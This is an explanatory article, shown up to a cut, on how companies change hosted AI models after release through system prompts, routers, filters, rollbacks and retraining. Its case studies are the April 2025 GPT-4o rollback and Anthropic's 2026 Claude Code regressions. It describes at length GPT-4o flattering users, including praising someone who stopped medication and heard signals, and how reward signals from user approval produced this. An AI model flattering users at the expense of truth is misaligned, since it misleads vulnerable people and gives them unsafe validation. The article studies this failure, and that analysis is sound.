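# Post-release fixes to model behavior through API updates and rollbacks

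## What can be changed in a hosted model after release

Training a language model produces its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how the model responds to text. The developer can then release the model in one of two ways. It can publish the weights, as OpenAI did in August 2025 with gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, so that anyone can download, keep, run and modify them. A model released this way is called open-weight. With a hosted model, the developer keeps the weights on its own machines, and people use the model through an app such as ChatGPT or through an API, the interface that other software uses to send requests.

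A company can change a hosted model's behavior for all users at once, without anyone installing anything, because every answer comes from machines that the company runs. It cannot change copies that users have downloaded to their own disks. Companies routinely update hosted models to fix faults, adjust the tone or shorten response times, and some updates introduce new faults.

A company can change more than a model's weights. Answers also depend on the text the operator adds to the question, filters, settings, and which model receives the request. Together with the weights, these make up the served system.

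### One request through a served system

When someone types a question into a chatbot app, the company's servers first check the account, and the operator can refuse the user or cap the number of requests at this stage. If the account belongs to a business with thousands of customers, a ban can cut off all of them. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, the company introduced user profiles in October 2026, which let a business that resells access tell Anthropic which customer each request is for. A ban can then apply to a single customer.

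A provider can also change the router, the program that picks a model for each request, to work around a weakness in one model until it can train a better version. In 2025 OpenAI used its router to send conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. On October 3, according to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI began releasing a retrained version of its faster model, GPT-5 Instant, and routing these conversations to it instead. OpenAI said the new version handled them as well as the reasoning models did.

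The operator's software puts a system prompt before the user's question, which is text that directs the model's behavior and that users do not normally see. Every conversation in Anthropic's apps starts with one, according to Anthropic's *System prompts*. It supplies current facts about the company's products and encourages habits such as discussing topics objectively. A fix made by editing the system prompt is a prompt patch, and it leaves the model's weights unchanged. Many prompt patches are minor. In May 2025, OpenAI edited GPT-4o's instructions so that a request for a picture would reliably start the image tool, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. A prompt patch can also be an emergency measure. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning that it flattered and agreed with users at the expense of truth or their interests. OpenAI edited the system prompt, which the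 programmer Simon Willison (2025) called a temporary fix, and also restored the earlier version of the model.

The weights then process the whole text, under settings that the operator controls. One setting is how long a reasoning model works before it answers. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI lowered this thinking time for two of the levels that ChatGPT users could choose, because it had seen that users preferred faster responses. By mistake, it also lowered a third level, Extended, which people select because they want more thinking. OpenAI restored that level on February 4 and explained the error in a note with the same date. Changing the number back was presumably quick, but the error had lasted 25 days.

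The company has to train the model further to change what it has learned. Post-training turns a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant through example answers and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a reward signal scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. To retrain a released model, a company repeats part of post-training with new examples or a different reward signal, tests the result, and replaces the old weights. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a company has done this. In March 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce teasers such as "You'll never believe", without stating whether it had retrained the model or edited its instructions. It pointed the matching API name at a newer model on the same day, which suggests a change in the weights.

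If a new version turns out badly, the company can restore the earlier one (a rollback), provided it has kept it. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it. The company meant the update to improve the length of responses, but its automated monitoring picked up a rise in content flags.

The operator can restrict or remove the tools a model uses, such as web search. In October 2026, Anthropic limited the page-fetching tool in its managed agents to web addresses that had already appeared in the session, such as in a user's message or a search result. The change was meant to make it harder for an attacker to send stolen data out through a web address. In May 2026, OpenAI removed the canvas feature, a workspace for writing and code, from two GPT-5.5 models.

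The last part an operator can change is the filter, typically a smaller model called a classifier that labels text as acceptable or not. The operator can tighten it without touching the main model. Some checks run while the model is still producing its answer. With GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI introduced monitoring that can stop a conversation for review, according to the *Changelog* for its API. Operators can also add to a model's output. Since November 2026, text from three Claude models already in service has carried a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that marks it as machine-made.

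When none of this is enough, or when the model is old, the company can withdraw it. For ordinary retirements, OpenAI promises API customers at least six months' notice for generally available models, three months for specialized variants, and sometimes only about two weeks for previews. It reserves the right to retire models faster for safety or legal compliance.

The times in the table below are order-of-magnitude estimates. They cover only the change itself, not the time it takes to notice a fault and decide what to do.

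| Part of the system | What the operator can change | Time to apply | Whom it reaches | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account checks | Bans, caps on requests | Minutes | Selected users, or everyone | Lift the limit |
| Router | Which model gets a request | Minutes to hours | Users of that app or model name | Restore the old rule |
| System prompt | Instructions on tone, topics and tools | Minutes to hours | Users of the app, usually not API customers | Restore the old text |
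| Settings | Thinking time and similar values | Minutes to hours | Users of that setting | Restore the old value |
| Weights, by rollback | Return to an earlier version | Hours to days | Everyone on the faulty version | Deploy the newer version again |
| Weights, by retraining | Learned behavior | Weeks or more | Everyone who gets the new version | Roll back |
| Tools and features | What the model can use | Hours to days | Users of the feature | Switch it back on |
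| Filters | What gets through | Minutes to days | Users of the app or API behind the filter | Loosen the filter |
| Whole model | Withdrawal | Hours in an emergency, otherwise after notice | Everyone using it | Return it to service |

### Snapshots and aliases

The model name in an API customer's requests determines whether a change of weights reaches them. A snapshot is one fixed, dated version of a model. An alias is a stable name that the provider can point to different snapshots over time. On January 13, 2026, for example, OpenAI moved the alias gpt-realtime-mini from an October 2025 snapshot to a December one. Software that used the alias got the newer model that day, but customers could stay on the older one, or return to it, by using the name gpt-realtime-mini-2025-10-06.

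Providers often change the model behind some aliases. OpenAI's chat-latest points to whatever model ChatGPT is using, and the company updated it five times between late May and late November 2026. Google replaces the model behind its "latest" names with each new release, after two weeks' notice by email. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, counted ten documented releases in nineteen months behind deepseek-chat, an alias from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

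The format of a model name doesn't reliably show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that model, while claude-sonnet-4-6, which has the same format, is itself a snapshot and will never point to anything else.

Even a snapshot's behavior can change after release. Anthropic promises not to change the weights behind a model ID, but it keeps the right to update the router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic, which selects each next word from the probabilities the model computes. It warns that these updates occasionally cause minor differences in behavior. Some customers may see larger differences. On September 25, 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug in how its software encoded images for them. It kept the same model names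 and advised customers who worked with images to rerun their tests.

A provider can also redirect a seemingly permanent model name to a different model. Google describes its "stable" models as ones that "usually don't change" and recommends them for most finished products. It released gemini-3.7-flash for general use on August 13, 2026. Eight weeks later, Google declared the model deprecated, meaning due for retirement, and began routing requests for it to gemini-3.8-flash. Businesses whose software still requested the older name were then using a different model, even though they had changed nothing.

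### One model name, different behavior

A chatbot and an API can give different answers under the same model name because the layers behind that name can differ. The app adds the company's system prompt, while API customers usually write their own. Anthropic states that its prompt updates do not apply to the API. Filters, thinking time and model weights may also differ. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, since October 2026 the name GPT-6 in ChatGPT's chat tab has referred to GPT-6 Sol on most paid plans and GPT-6 Luna on free ones, while the "Pro" reasoning option uses GPT-6 Astra.

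Users of the apps have little way to check which version of a model they are using. Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the seven providers in their sample with both a chatbot and an API disclosed which dated snapshot the chatbot used. Researchers who test a model through the API therefore cannot assume that their results hold for the app, which is how most of the public uses the model.

The same problem arises when several companies host one model. By default, Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI's own API does not. Hosts may also run a model at different numerical precisions, and lower precision can alter its answers. Together AI states the precision at which it runs the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, but its competitor Groq does not.

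Abraham and Bucknall sort these changes into three groups. Model-layer changes, which affect the weights, are further post-training, distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one) and quantization (storing the weights at lower precision to save memory and computing). System-layer changes affect what surrounds the weights, including system prompts, classifiers, routing, tools, the components that look up documents, the computing budget for each answer, and the tokenizer, which cuts text into the units a model processes. Surface-layer changes cover differences between a chatbot and an API, and the substitution of one model for another in the middle of a session. The groups overlap, because surface-layer changes are often system-layer changes seen from the user's side. For example, if a company edits the prompt in its app but not in its API, that system-layer change creates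 a difference between the two surfaces.

The grouping is useful mainly because people tend to think of an "update" as new weights, but much of what operators change is outside the weights. A silent update is a change to a served system that affects its behavior and that the company does not publicly disclose. An unannounced change to a filter can therefore count even if the weights stay the same. Silent updates weaken what Abraham and Bucknall call the chain of custody, a checkable link from a published safety evaluation to the exact system now being served. Their scorecard measures how well providers maintain that link.

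### Choosing a response to a faulty model

The layers give an operator a choice of responses when something goes wrong, some much more drastic than others. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), published by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, was an early attempt to put these responses in order. It lists five categories: restricting particular users, limiting how often people may use the model, restricting its capabilities or features, prohibiting certain uses, and shutting it down. Shutdown ranges from taking the model off the market to destroying it. A company can combine these measures. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, people use a model to run a destabilization campaign against a small country, and the company brings back an hourly limit on prompts for everyone except customers it has approved in advance, such as emergency services.

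Because their concern was catastrophic risk, most of the entries on the list restrict access to a model or what it can do. The list omits system prompt edits and mentions returning to a previous version only in passing, under removal from the market, though the everyday repairs of 2025 and 2026 have relied heavily on both methods. O'Brien and colleagues also worried that companies would be less willing to shut down a model once many products depended on it, a concern that is still relevant. Microsoft had pulled its Tay chatbot after 16 hours and Meta its Galactica model after three days, before other products depended on either. The institute's follow-up, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), added that such measures need thresholds for when to act and continuous monitoring to show when a model has crossed one.

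O'Brien and colleagues excluded open-weight models from their framework because restrictions on those models are "largely unenforceable". Every change on the list depends on the company's control over access to the model, and that control also lets the company make changes its users would not have wanted.

Changes to a model differ in who can make them, who can see them, and who can reverse them. Anyone who holds a copy of a downloaded model can do all three with that copy. If a provider points an alias to a new snapshot, an API customer can request the older one for as long as the provider still serves it, but can't avoid a new filter this way. Users of a chatbot app depend on the company to announce changes and reverse bad ones.

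## Returning to an earlier version: the GPT-4o rollback of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and endorsed ideas that it should have questioned, and OpenAI began restoring the earlier version three days after completing the rollout. The rollback is better documented than most. OpenAI published a short statement on April 29, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and a longer account on May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), published later that year by New York Times reporters Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries, draws on the newspaper's interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

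### Rollout and reversal

OpenAI began the rollout on April 24 and completed it the next day. The company expected the change to be fairly subtle and said little about it in the release notes. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality".

Users quickly began posting examples of absurd praise. In one, reported by VentureBeat (2025), ChatGPT said a joke plan to sell excrement on a stick was genius and suggested putting $30,000 into it. Other answers could have done harm. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), when a user wrote that they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth. At least one person who got this kind of reply was pretending to have delusions, but the model couldn't have detected that.

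OpenAI watched usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday, April 27, it saw clearly that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the worst effects quickly, and on Monday it started a full rollback, which took around 24 hours. By then, the faulty version had been in general use for about four days, in a service with 500 million weekly users.

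OpenAI's brief explanation for the 24 hours was that it wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. The way large services generally work helps explain this. A service like ChatGPT runs many copies of a model, each with its weights held in the memory of several specialized processors. To switch one copy, engineers stop sending it requests, let it finish the answers in progress, load the old weights, and test it before sending it requests again. Switching every copy at once would take the service offline, and switching too many would leave the rest unable to handle the load. Engineers therefore work in batches, usually starting with a small share of traffic to watch for errors and slow responses. They must also check that the older model still works with any surrounding software that has changed since it last ran. Editing a system prompt avoids nearly all of this because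 it changes only text.

OpenAI confirmed that the instruction "Try to match the user's vibe" in the old system prompt did not cause the problem. Some early coverage had blamed the old prompt because the prompt edit came first and people could read it. OpenAI's Aidan McLaughlin encouraged this reading when he wrote on X that the company had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". Willison compared leaked copies of the old prompt and the new one, which told the model to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". He later corrected his post, citing OpenAI's confirmation and other people's reports that the vibe instruction had been in the prompt for much longer. Fortune (2025) mentioned the leaked prompt as a possible cause but added that the problem probably went deeper. In July, Georgetown Law was still listing McLaughlin's explanation without the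 correction.

In its May 2 account, OpenAI attributed the problem to post-training. The new prompt could suppress a tendency the model had learned, but removing it required different weights. Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behavior, made a similar point in a Reddit question-and-answer session hours after the rollback. VentureBeat reported that she considered system prompts too blunt for subtle behavior such as disagreeing gracefully.

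### How training made the model sycophantic

OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT by repeating post-training. In the year after the model's launch, the company released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. For each update, engineers tested many small changes to the training process separately, then combined the promising ones in a single model. The reinforcement learning used several reward signals, including whether an answer was correct, whether it was safe, whether users liked it, and whether it followed the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. The resulting behavior depends on the signals and their weights.

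The April update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory (what ChatGPT retains from a user's earlier conversations) and better use of user feedback. Each had looked beneficial when engineers tested it alone. The feedback change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. According to OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

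An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a user shares a weak business plan, and the model can give either a candid answer or a flattering one. The primary signal scores the candid answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6. User feedback scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If user feedback carries a share *w* of the total weight and the primary signal carries the rest, the combined scores are:

- candid answer: 0.8 × (1 − *w*) + 0.5 × *w* = 0.8 − 0.3*w*
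- flattering answer: 0.6 × (1 − *w*) + 0.9 × *w* = 0.6 + 0.3*w*

The scores are equal when 0.2 = 0.6*w*, so the flattering answer wins once feedback carries more than a third of the weight.

| Weight on user feedback | Candid answer | Flattering answer | Training favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | Candid |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 | Candid |
| 1/3 | 0.70 | 0.70 | Neither |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 | Flattering |

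The primary signal scores the candid answer higher by the same margin in the last row as in the first, but it no longer decides the outcome. At a weight of 0.4, the flattering answer leads only slightly, but reinforcement learning can turn a small lead into a strong tendency because it reinforces the higher-scoring kind of answer over a very large number of examples.

Testing each change separately can mislead. Using the same numbers, suppose two changes each add a signal with a weight of 0.2, and both signals score answers the way user feedback does. With either change alone, the candid answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. With both, the new signals have a combined weight of 0.4, and the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68. OpenAI has not published its real weights or scores, so nobody outside the company can tell how close the earlier versions were to the point where flattering answers would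 win.

A thumbs-down is often useful because it usually means something went wrong with an answer, but thumbs-up data is less reliable. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) relays a point from John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, that sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. With the buttons in ChatGPT, the same person always does both. Someone asking about their own business plan has a reason to reward praise that a stranger reading the same conversation would not have. Myra Cheng and colleagues conclude in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that users prefer sycophancy and that it drives engagement, which leaves companies little incentive to reduce it.

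It is unclear whether OpenAI had trained on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings before. Willison was surprised that this appeared to be the first time, since the company had collected the ratings for years. But in its April 29 statement, OpenAI described teaching its models with this feedback as a normal practice, so it may already have used the ratings in some other form.

The role of memory is also uncertain. OpenAI said that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem* (2025), predicted that memory would make flattery more effective, because a model could use what it remembered about a user to say what that user wanted to hear. The employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries blamed feedback more directly. They said that several teams examined the parts of the update that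 Monday and found that training had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked. OpenAI could have separated the causes by retraining the model with one change left out at a time, but it has published no such experiment.

### The checks before launch

OpenAI had several kinds of tests that might have caught the problem. Its offline evaluations use fixed sets of questions to test a model's mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. The update did well on these evaluations, including those that tested behavior, but OpenAI later concluded that they were not broad or deep enough to detect sycophancy.

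The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users, whereas a sycophantic model harms people who ask in good faith. OpenAI also tested answers on subjects such as suicide and health, but its tests for hallucination and deception were mainly used to track progress and did not directly block a launch. It reserved red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, for frontier models and risky new products.

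The strongest support for the update came from A/B tests, in which a company gives a new version to a small group of users and compares the results with those of the existing version. OpenAI tested a handful of candidates, and the best performer was a version that staff came to call HH. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. But OpenAI judged these tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same data it had just added to the reward. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well in a test of approval, regardless of how it wins that approval. The tests also didn't reliably show how people would feel about the model after weeks of use. OpenAI said on April 29 that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

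Hands-on testing came closest to catching the fault. Before each launch, experienced staff talk with the new model at length, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Some of them said the update's behavior "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a clearer warning from the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone. They report that the team found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy, and the article places this before the launch decision. If this account is right, some of OpenAI's own experts had identified the sycophancy before the company decided to launch the update.

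A model that tells people they are right can also do harm in a neutral tone. When Cheng's team published its research in *Science* in March 2026, co-author Cinoo Lee told reporters that tone had no bearing on the results (Fortune, 2026). The team had varied the tone of the answers but kept their content the same. A tester who listens mainly for gushing may therefore pass a harmful model.

OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. It had research projects on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but had not made them part of the launch process. The gap was surprising because the Model Spec explicitly told models not to be sycophantic, and Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022. Georgetown Law also points to two public datasets for testing it. Outsiders built new tests in days. On April 30 the security researcher Joseph Thacker published a benchmark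 he had made with a friend, described in *Introducing the Glazing Score* (2025), and the developer Tim Duffy released another, syco-bench, at about the same time. Such quick tests may be crude, but even a crude one might have backed the expert testers' vague unease with a number to weigh against the A/B results.

Some testers had a bad feeling about the update, but it had done well on OpenAI's metrics. OpenAI launched it because the users who had tried it liked it, and later called this "the wrong call". In its account, OpenAI doesn't mention whether the ease of reversing an update made the launch seem less risky.

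Willison compared OpenAI's account to a good postmortem of a service outage and thought the biggest mistake was trusting the metrics over the vibe checks. Mowshowitz was harsher, though he thanked OpenAI for the disclosure. He would give the expert testers a veto, so that if they collectively thought something was off, the model could not launch until others persuaded them otherwise. This would have stopped or at least delayed HH. It would presumably also delay some harmless updates, since people who work closely with a model can dislike a change simply because it is new. But delaying a personality update by a few days does little harm, and in this case it would have given OpenAI time to find out what was bothering its testers.

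### What the rollback restored

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to GG, a version it had released in late March. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, names a snapshot from November 2024. OpenAI said only that it had restored the "previous" version. The late-March version is more likely, because that account comes from reporting inside the company and OpenAI had updated the model since November.

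GG was sycophantic too. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic and annoying, and Fortune reported that the flattery seemed to come from a series of updates. OpenAI could have gone back further, but it did not want to lose the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. A rollback replaces all the model's weights, so a company can't use one to keep a version's better mathematics and drop its flattery. To do both, it has to train a new version.

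There had been warnings about ChatGPT before HH. In March, Altman and other leaders received a flurry of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but were not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress, so the company did not see how common such exchanges were. The Times eventually found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These figures don't show which version each person was using, or that the chatbot caused the crisis. But at least one of the people who died had begun discussing suicide with it in March, before the April update.

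HH may have drawn attention away from its predecessor's sycophancy. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that people noticed GPT-4o's sycophancy only because the model was so bad at it, VentureBeat reported. After OpenAI withdrew HH, the most ridiculous answers became rarer and public pressure eased, but the restored predecessor was still sycophantic in less obvious ways.

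The first checks of the restored model were informal. When a reporter for CNN (2025) asked ChatGPT whether she was a god, it replied that no evidence supported the idea literally but offered to explore it as a metaphor. This was better than the answers from the weekend, but one question is weak evidence because the model gives different answers to different people.

Steven Adler, who had led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, ran his own, more systematic tests for sycophancy. He introduced them on May 8 in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025). He wanted to know whether ChatGPT had been fixed and what a sycophancy test would have shown if OpenAI had run one before the launch. He thought the company should certainly have had such tests, but he worried that preventing this kind of misbehavior might be much harder than adding a test.

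Later research suggests one reason for this. Many tests of sycophancy check whether a model gives up a correct answer when the user disagrees. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *ELEPHANT* that such tests miss what they call social sycophancy, the excessive protection of a user's desired self-image. Suppose a user writes that they think they did something wrong, and the model answers that they did not. A test for agreement would count this answer as independent because it contradicts the user, yet it may be what the user hoped to hear.

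To measure this, the researchers used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Futurism's *Calling a Spade a Shovel* reports that in 4,000 such posts, the models sided with users whom the forum had judged to be in the wrong 42 percent of the time. The forum's verdicts are only a rough standard for good advice. The figure also pools eight models, including GPT-4o, so it doesn't measure how well the rollback worked. It suggests that moderate sycophancy was common across the industry, which would make it hard for any company to find an earlier version without the problem to restore.

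In October 2025, after OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model, the nonprofit Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University compared the two more directly. They found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report. It also gave advice suited to the user's condition rather than a generic suggestion to call a crisis hotline, but it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. The study did not measure flattery itself, but its results fit the employees' account that the rollback had removed only the worst version and that the larger improvement came from a newly trained model.

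### OpenAI's commitments

OpenAI promised a number of changes in its two statements. Outsiders can check some of them, but most concern decisions inside the company.

| Promise | Public evidence since |
|---|---|
| Test for sycophancy before launches | Hill and Valentino-DeVries report only that such tests were already in development and that OpenAI concluded it needed them urgently |
| Let behavior problems block a launch, even if the metrics look good | Hard to check, since the public rarely hears of a launch that did not happen |
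| Offer an opt-in "alpha" test to some users | Hard to check, since OpenAI promised this only "in some cases" |
| Give hands-on testing more weight in launch decisions | An internal matter, with no outside check |
| Improve offline evaluations and A/B tests | Published evaluations of an October 2025 update, including emotional reliance |
| Announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations | Partly kept: many small updates now appear in release notes, often with little detail |
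| Let users choose among default personalities | Kept: by November 2025 the options included "candid", "quirky" and "friendly" |

The best public evidence of better testing is OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). It covers the October 3 update, which retrained ChatGPT's default model to handle conversations with people in distress, and compares the new version with the one from August 15. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on the update and reports that it cut unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80 percent. One of the new benchmarks measures emotional reliance, which in April was still studied only in research projects. OpenAI graded its own model and published the results more than three weeks after deploying the update, but it had published no evaluation when it released a change of similar scope in April.

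OpenAI's record on disclosure is uneven. It announced the June 2025 o4-mini rollback, which few users would have noticed, but when it cut thinking time by mistake in January 2026, it disclosed the error only after fixing it.

Georgetown Law noted in a July 2025 brief that OpenAI had released only high-level summaries of its fixes for sycophancy and had not arranged for independent verification. Georgetown Law asked which training data and settings the company had changed and how it had tested the results. Someone who received bad advice on April 26 could read on OpenAI's website that the model had been validating doubts and urging impulsive actions, but Georgetown Law also asked whether anyone had told affected users that this might apply to their own conversations.

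On April 29, OpenAI said it would change how it collects and uses feedback to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This could help if the company can measure long-term satisfaction separately from how often people return. But OpenAI did not promise to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. Mowshowitz objected that this left the underlying problem in place, and wanted the company to use the ratings only to assess a model.

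OpenAI has remained under pressure to get people to return to ChatGPT. In October 2025, when GPT-5 was the default model, ChatGPT's head, Nick Turley, told employees that the safer model was not connecting with users and that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, his message linked to a memo of goals, one of which was to increase daily users by 5 percent before the end of the year.

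## Editing instructions and retraining: quick and lasting fixes

OpenAI edited GPT-4o's system prompt late on a Sunday night, before it began restoring the old weights. Editing the system prompt is usually a company's quickest fix, and retraining the model is usually its slowest. Both can have side effects, which companies have sometimes taken weeks to notice.

### Why a prompt patch is quick, and why it can fail

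A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing the probability of every possible next token from all the text so far, including the system prompt. If the operator adds a sentence to the prompt, those probabilities shift in every conversation that starts afterwards. Engineers only have to edit the text, run whatever tests they have time for and release the new version. They need no training examples, and they can remove the sentence just as quickly.

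Editing a model's instructions doesn't change its weights, so the underlying tendency remains. Suppose a model flatters 10 percent of the people who show it a business plan, which is odds of 1 to 9. If a new instruction divides those odds by 20, to 1 to 180, the rate falls to about 0.6 percent. That is a large improvement, but in a service with a million such conversations a day, the model would still flatter about 5,500 people daily. It would also flatter people at the original rate if they used the same weights without the instruction, for example through the API.

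An instruction may also work better at the start of a conversation than later. After an hour of chat, the model is responding to thousands of words besides the system prompt, including its own earlier answers. If those answers were flattering, they make further flattery more likely.

Instructions can also interact. The system prompt of a commercial product can run to many pages, and the model responds to all of it at once. A request for short answers may be harmless on its own but harmful alongside another instruction that already discourages explanation. The same instruction can affect two models differently. Engineers therefore have to test each new instruction, because they can't predict its effect just by reading it.

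### A length limit that made Claude worse at coding

Anthropic learned this in April 2026 with Claude Code, an agent that reads a software project, edits files and runs commands for the user. Customers had been complaining for weeks that it had become worse. In a postmortem dated April 23, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company traced the complaints to three separate changes, one of which was a prompt patch. The changes also affected two related products.

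The patch was meant to make Claude Opus 4.7, then Anthropic's newest model, less wordy. The extra words helped it with hard problems but used more computing power. Anthropic addressed the wordiness through training, the way the product displayed the model's thinking, and the system prompt. One line added to the prompt limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls, such as running a command or opening a file. It also limited final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more detail.

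Staff tested the new prompt for several weeks, and none of their evaluations showed a decline. Anthropic released it with Opus 4.7 on April 16. While investigating the complaints, the company ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6. Anthropic removed the line on April 20.

Anthropic did not explain exactly how the length limit hurt coding. A likely reason is that an agent's remarks between steps also serve as its notes. When it writes about a file, those words become part of the text it works from later, and a 25-word limit leaves little room for a plan or a list of what it has ruled out.

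The company found the harmful line by ablation, which means removing parts of a system to see what each one contributes. Engineers first run a set of tests with the full prompt. They then delete one line, rerun the tests, put the line back and repeat with the next. If scores rise when a line is missing, that line was probably harmful.

Ablation can miss harmful lines when lines interact. Anthropic said they did here, with the length limit hurting coding in combination with other prompt changes. If two lines each demand brevity and either is enough to spoil the results, removing only one changes nothing because the other is still there, so testing lines one at a time would miss both. Engineers could test every combination, but a 20-line prompt has more than a million, compared with 21 test runs for removing one line at a time. In practice, they have to guess which lines might interact.

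Small losses are also hard to tell from chance. Suppose a model solves about 70 percent of 500 test tasks, and engineers run the test once with each of two versions of a prompt. If the results are independent, chance alone will typically produce a gap of about three percentage points. The engineers would need nearly 1,900 tasks per version to be fairly confident that a three-point drop was real. Anthropic didn't publish the size of the evaluation that exposed the problem, so outsiders can't tell how much chance may have affected the 3 percent figure.

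### Three faults at once

The other two faults lay in a setting and in the software around the model.

| Change | In effect in 2026 | Models | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default thinking effort | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Less intelligent work |
| Repeated deletion of earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool |
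| Length limits in the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Worse coding |

Anthropic made the first change on purpose. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen, so the company made medium effort the default and explained this in the product. When users complained, it added notices that they could switch back. Most users stayed on medium, and Anthropic eventually restored the higher setting.

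The second change contained a bug. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation so that the model can refer back to why it made an edit. Anthropic wanted to delete old reasoning once when a user came back after more than an hour, to make the session cheaper to resume. Instead, the software deleted it at every turn for the rest of the session, leaving Claude with less and less record of its reasons as it worked. The bug had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

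These faults were hard to separate because they reached different people at different times. Between March 26 and April 7, users who kept the default effort and returned to old sessions had both problems, while those who chose high effort and finished each job in one sitting had neither. The length limit arrived six days after engineers fixed the deletion bug, so a customer who had just seen Claude Code improve would have seen it decline again, as if the fix had failed. Anthropic wrote that the combined effect looked from the outside like broad and inconsistent degradation.

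Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, but at first it couldn't distinguish them from normal variation in user feedback. Its own evaluations did not reproduce the faults. Two unrelated experiments hid the deletion bug, one of them by changing how the program displayed thinking. The company says that specific, reproducible examples from users made the diagnosis possible.

None of the three changes altered the model's weights, and Anthropic said the API was unaffected. But customers may not be able to tell whether a decline in quality comes from the prompt or the model.

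Anthropic promises to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to continue running ablations. It will also restrict instructions written for one model to that model. The length limit was meant to fix a problem with Opus 4.7, but it also reached users of two older models. Changes that might make Claude less capable will go out gradually, after a waiting period. These precautions make prompt patches slower. The delay is reasonable for a change meant to save words, but a company trying to stop a chatbot from endorsing someone's delusions has less time to wait.

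### The goblins in OpenAI's models

Anthropic could fix its fault by deleting the sentence that had caused it. OpenAI had a harder problem with goblins, which it described in *Where the goblins came from* (2026).

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was strangely overfamiliar. The company started to look for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had come across "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked it to include those words in the search. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175 percent since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. The model was using both words in metaphors. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

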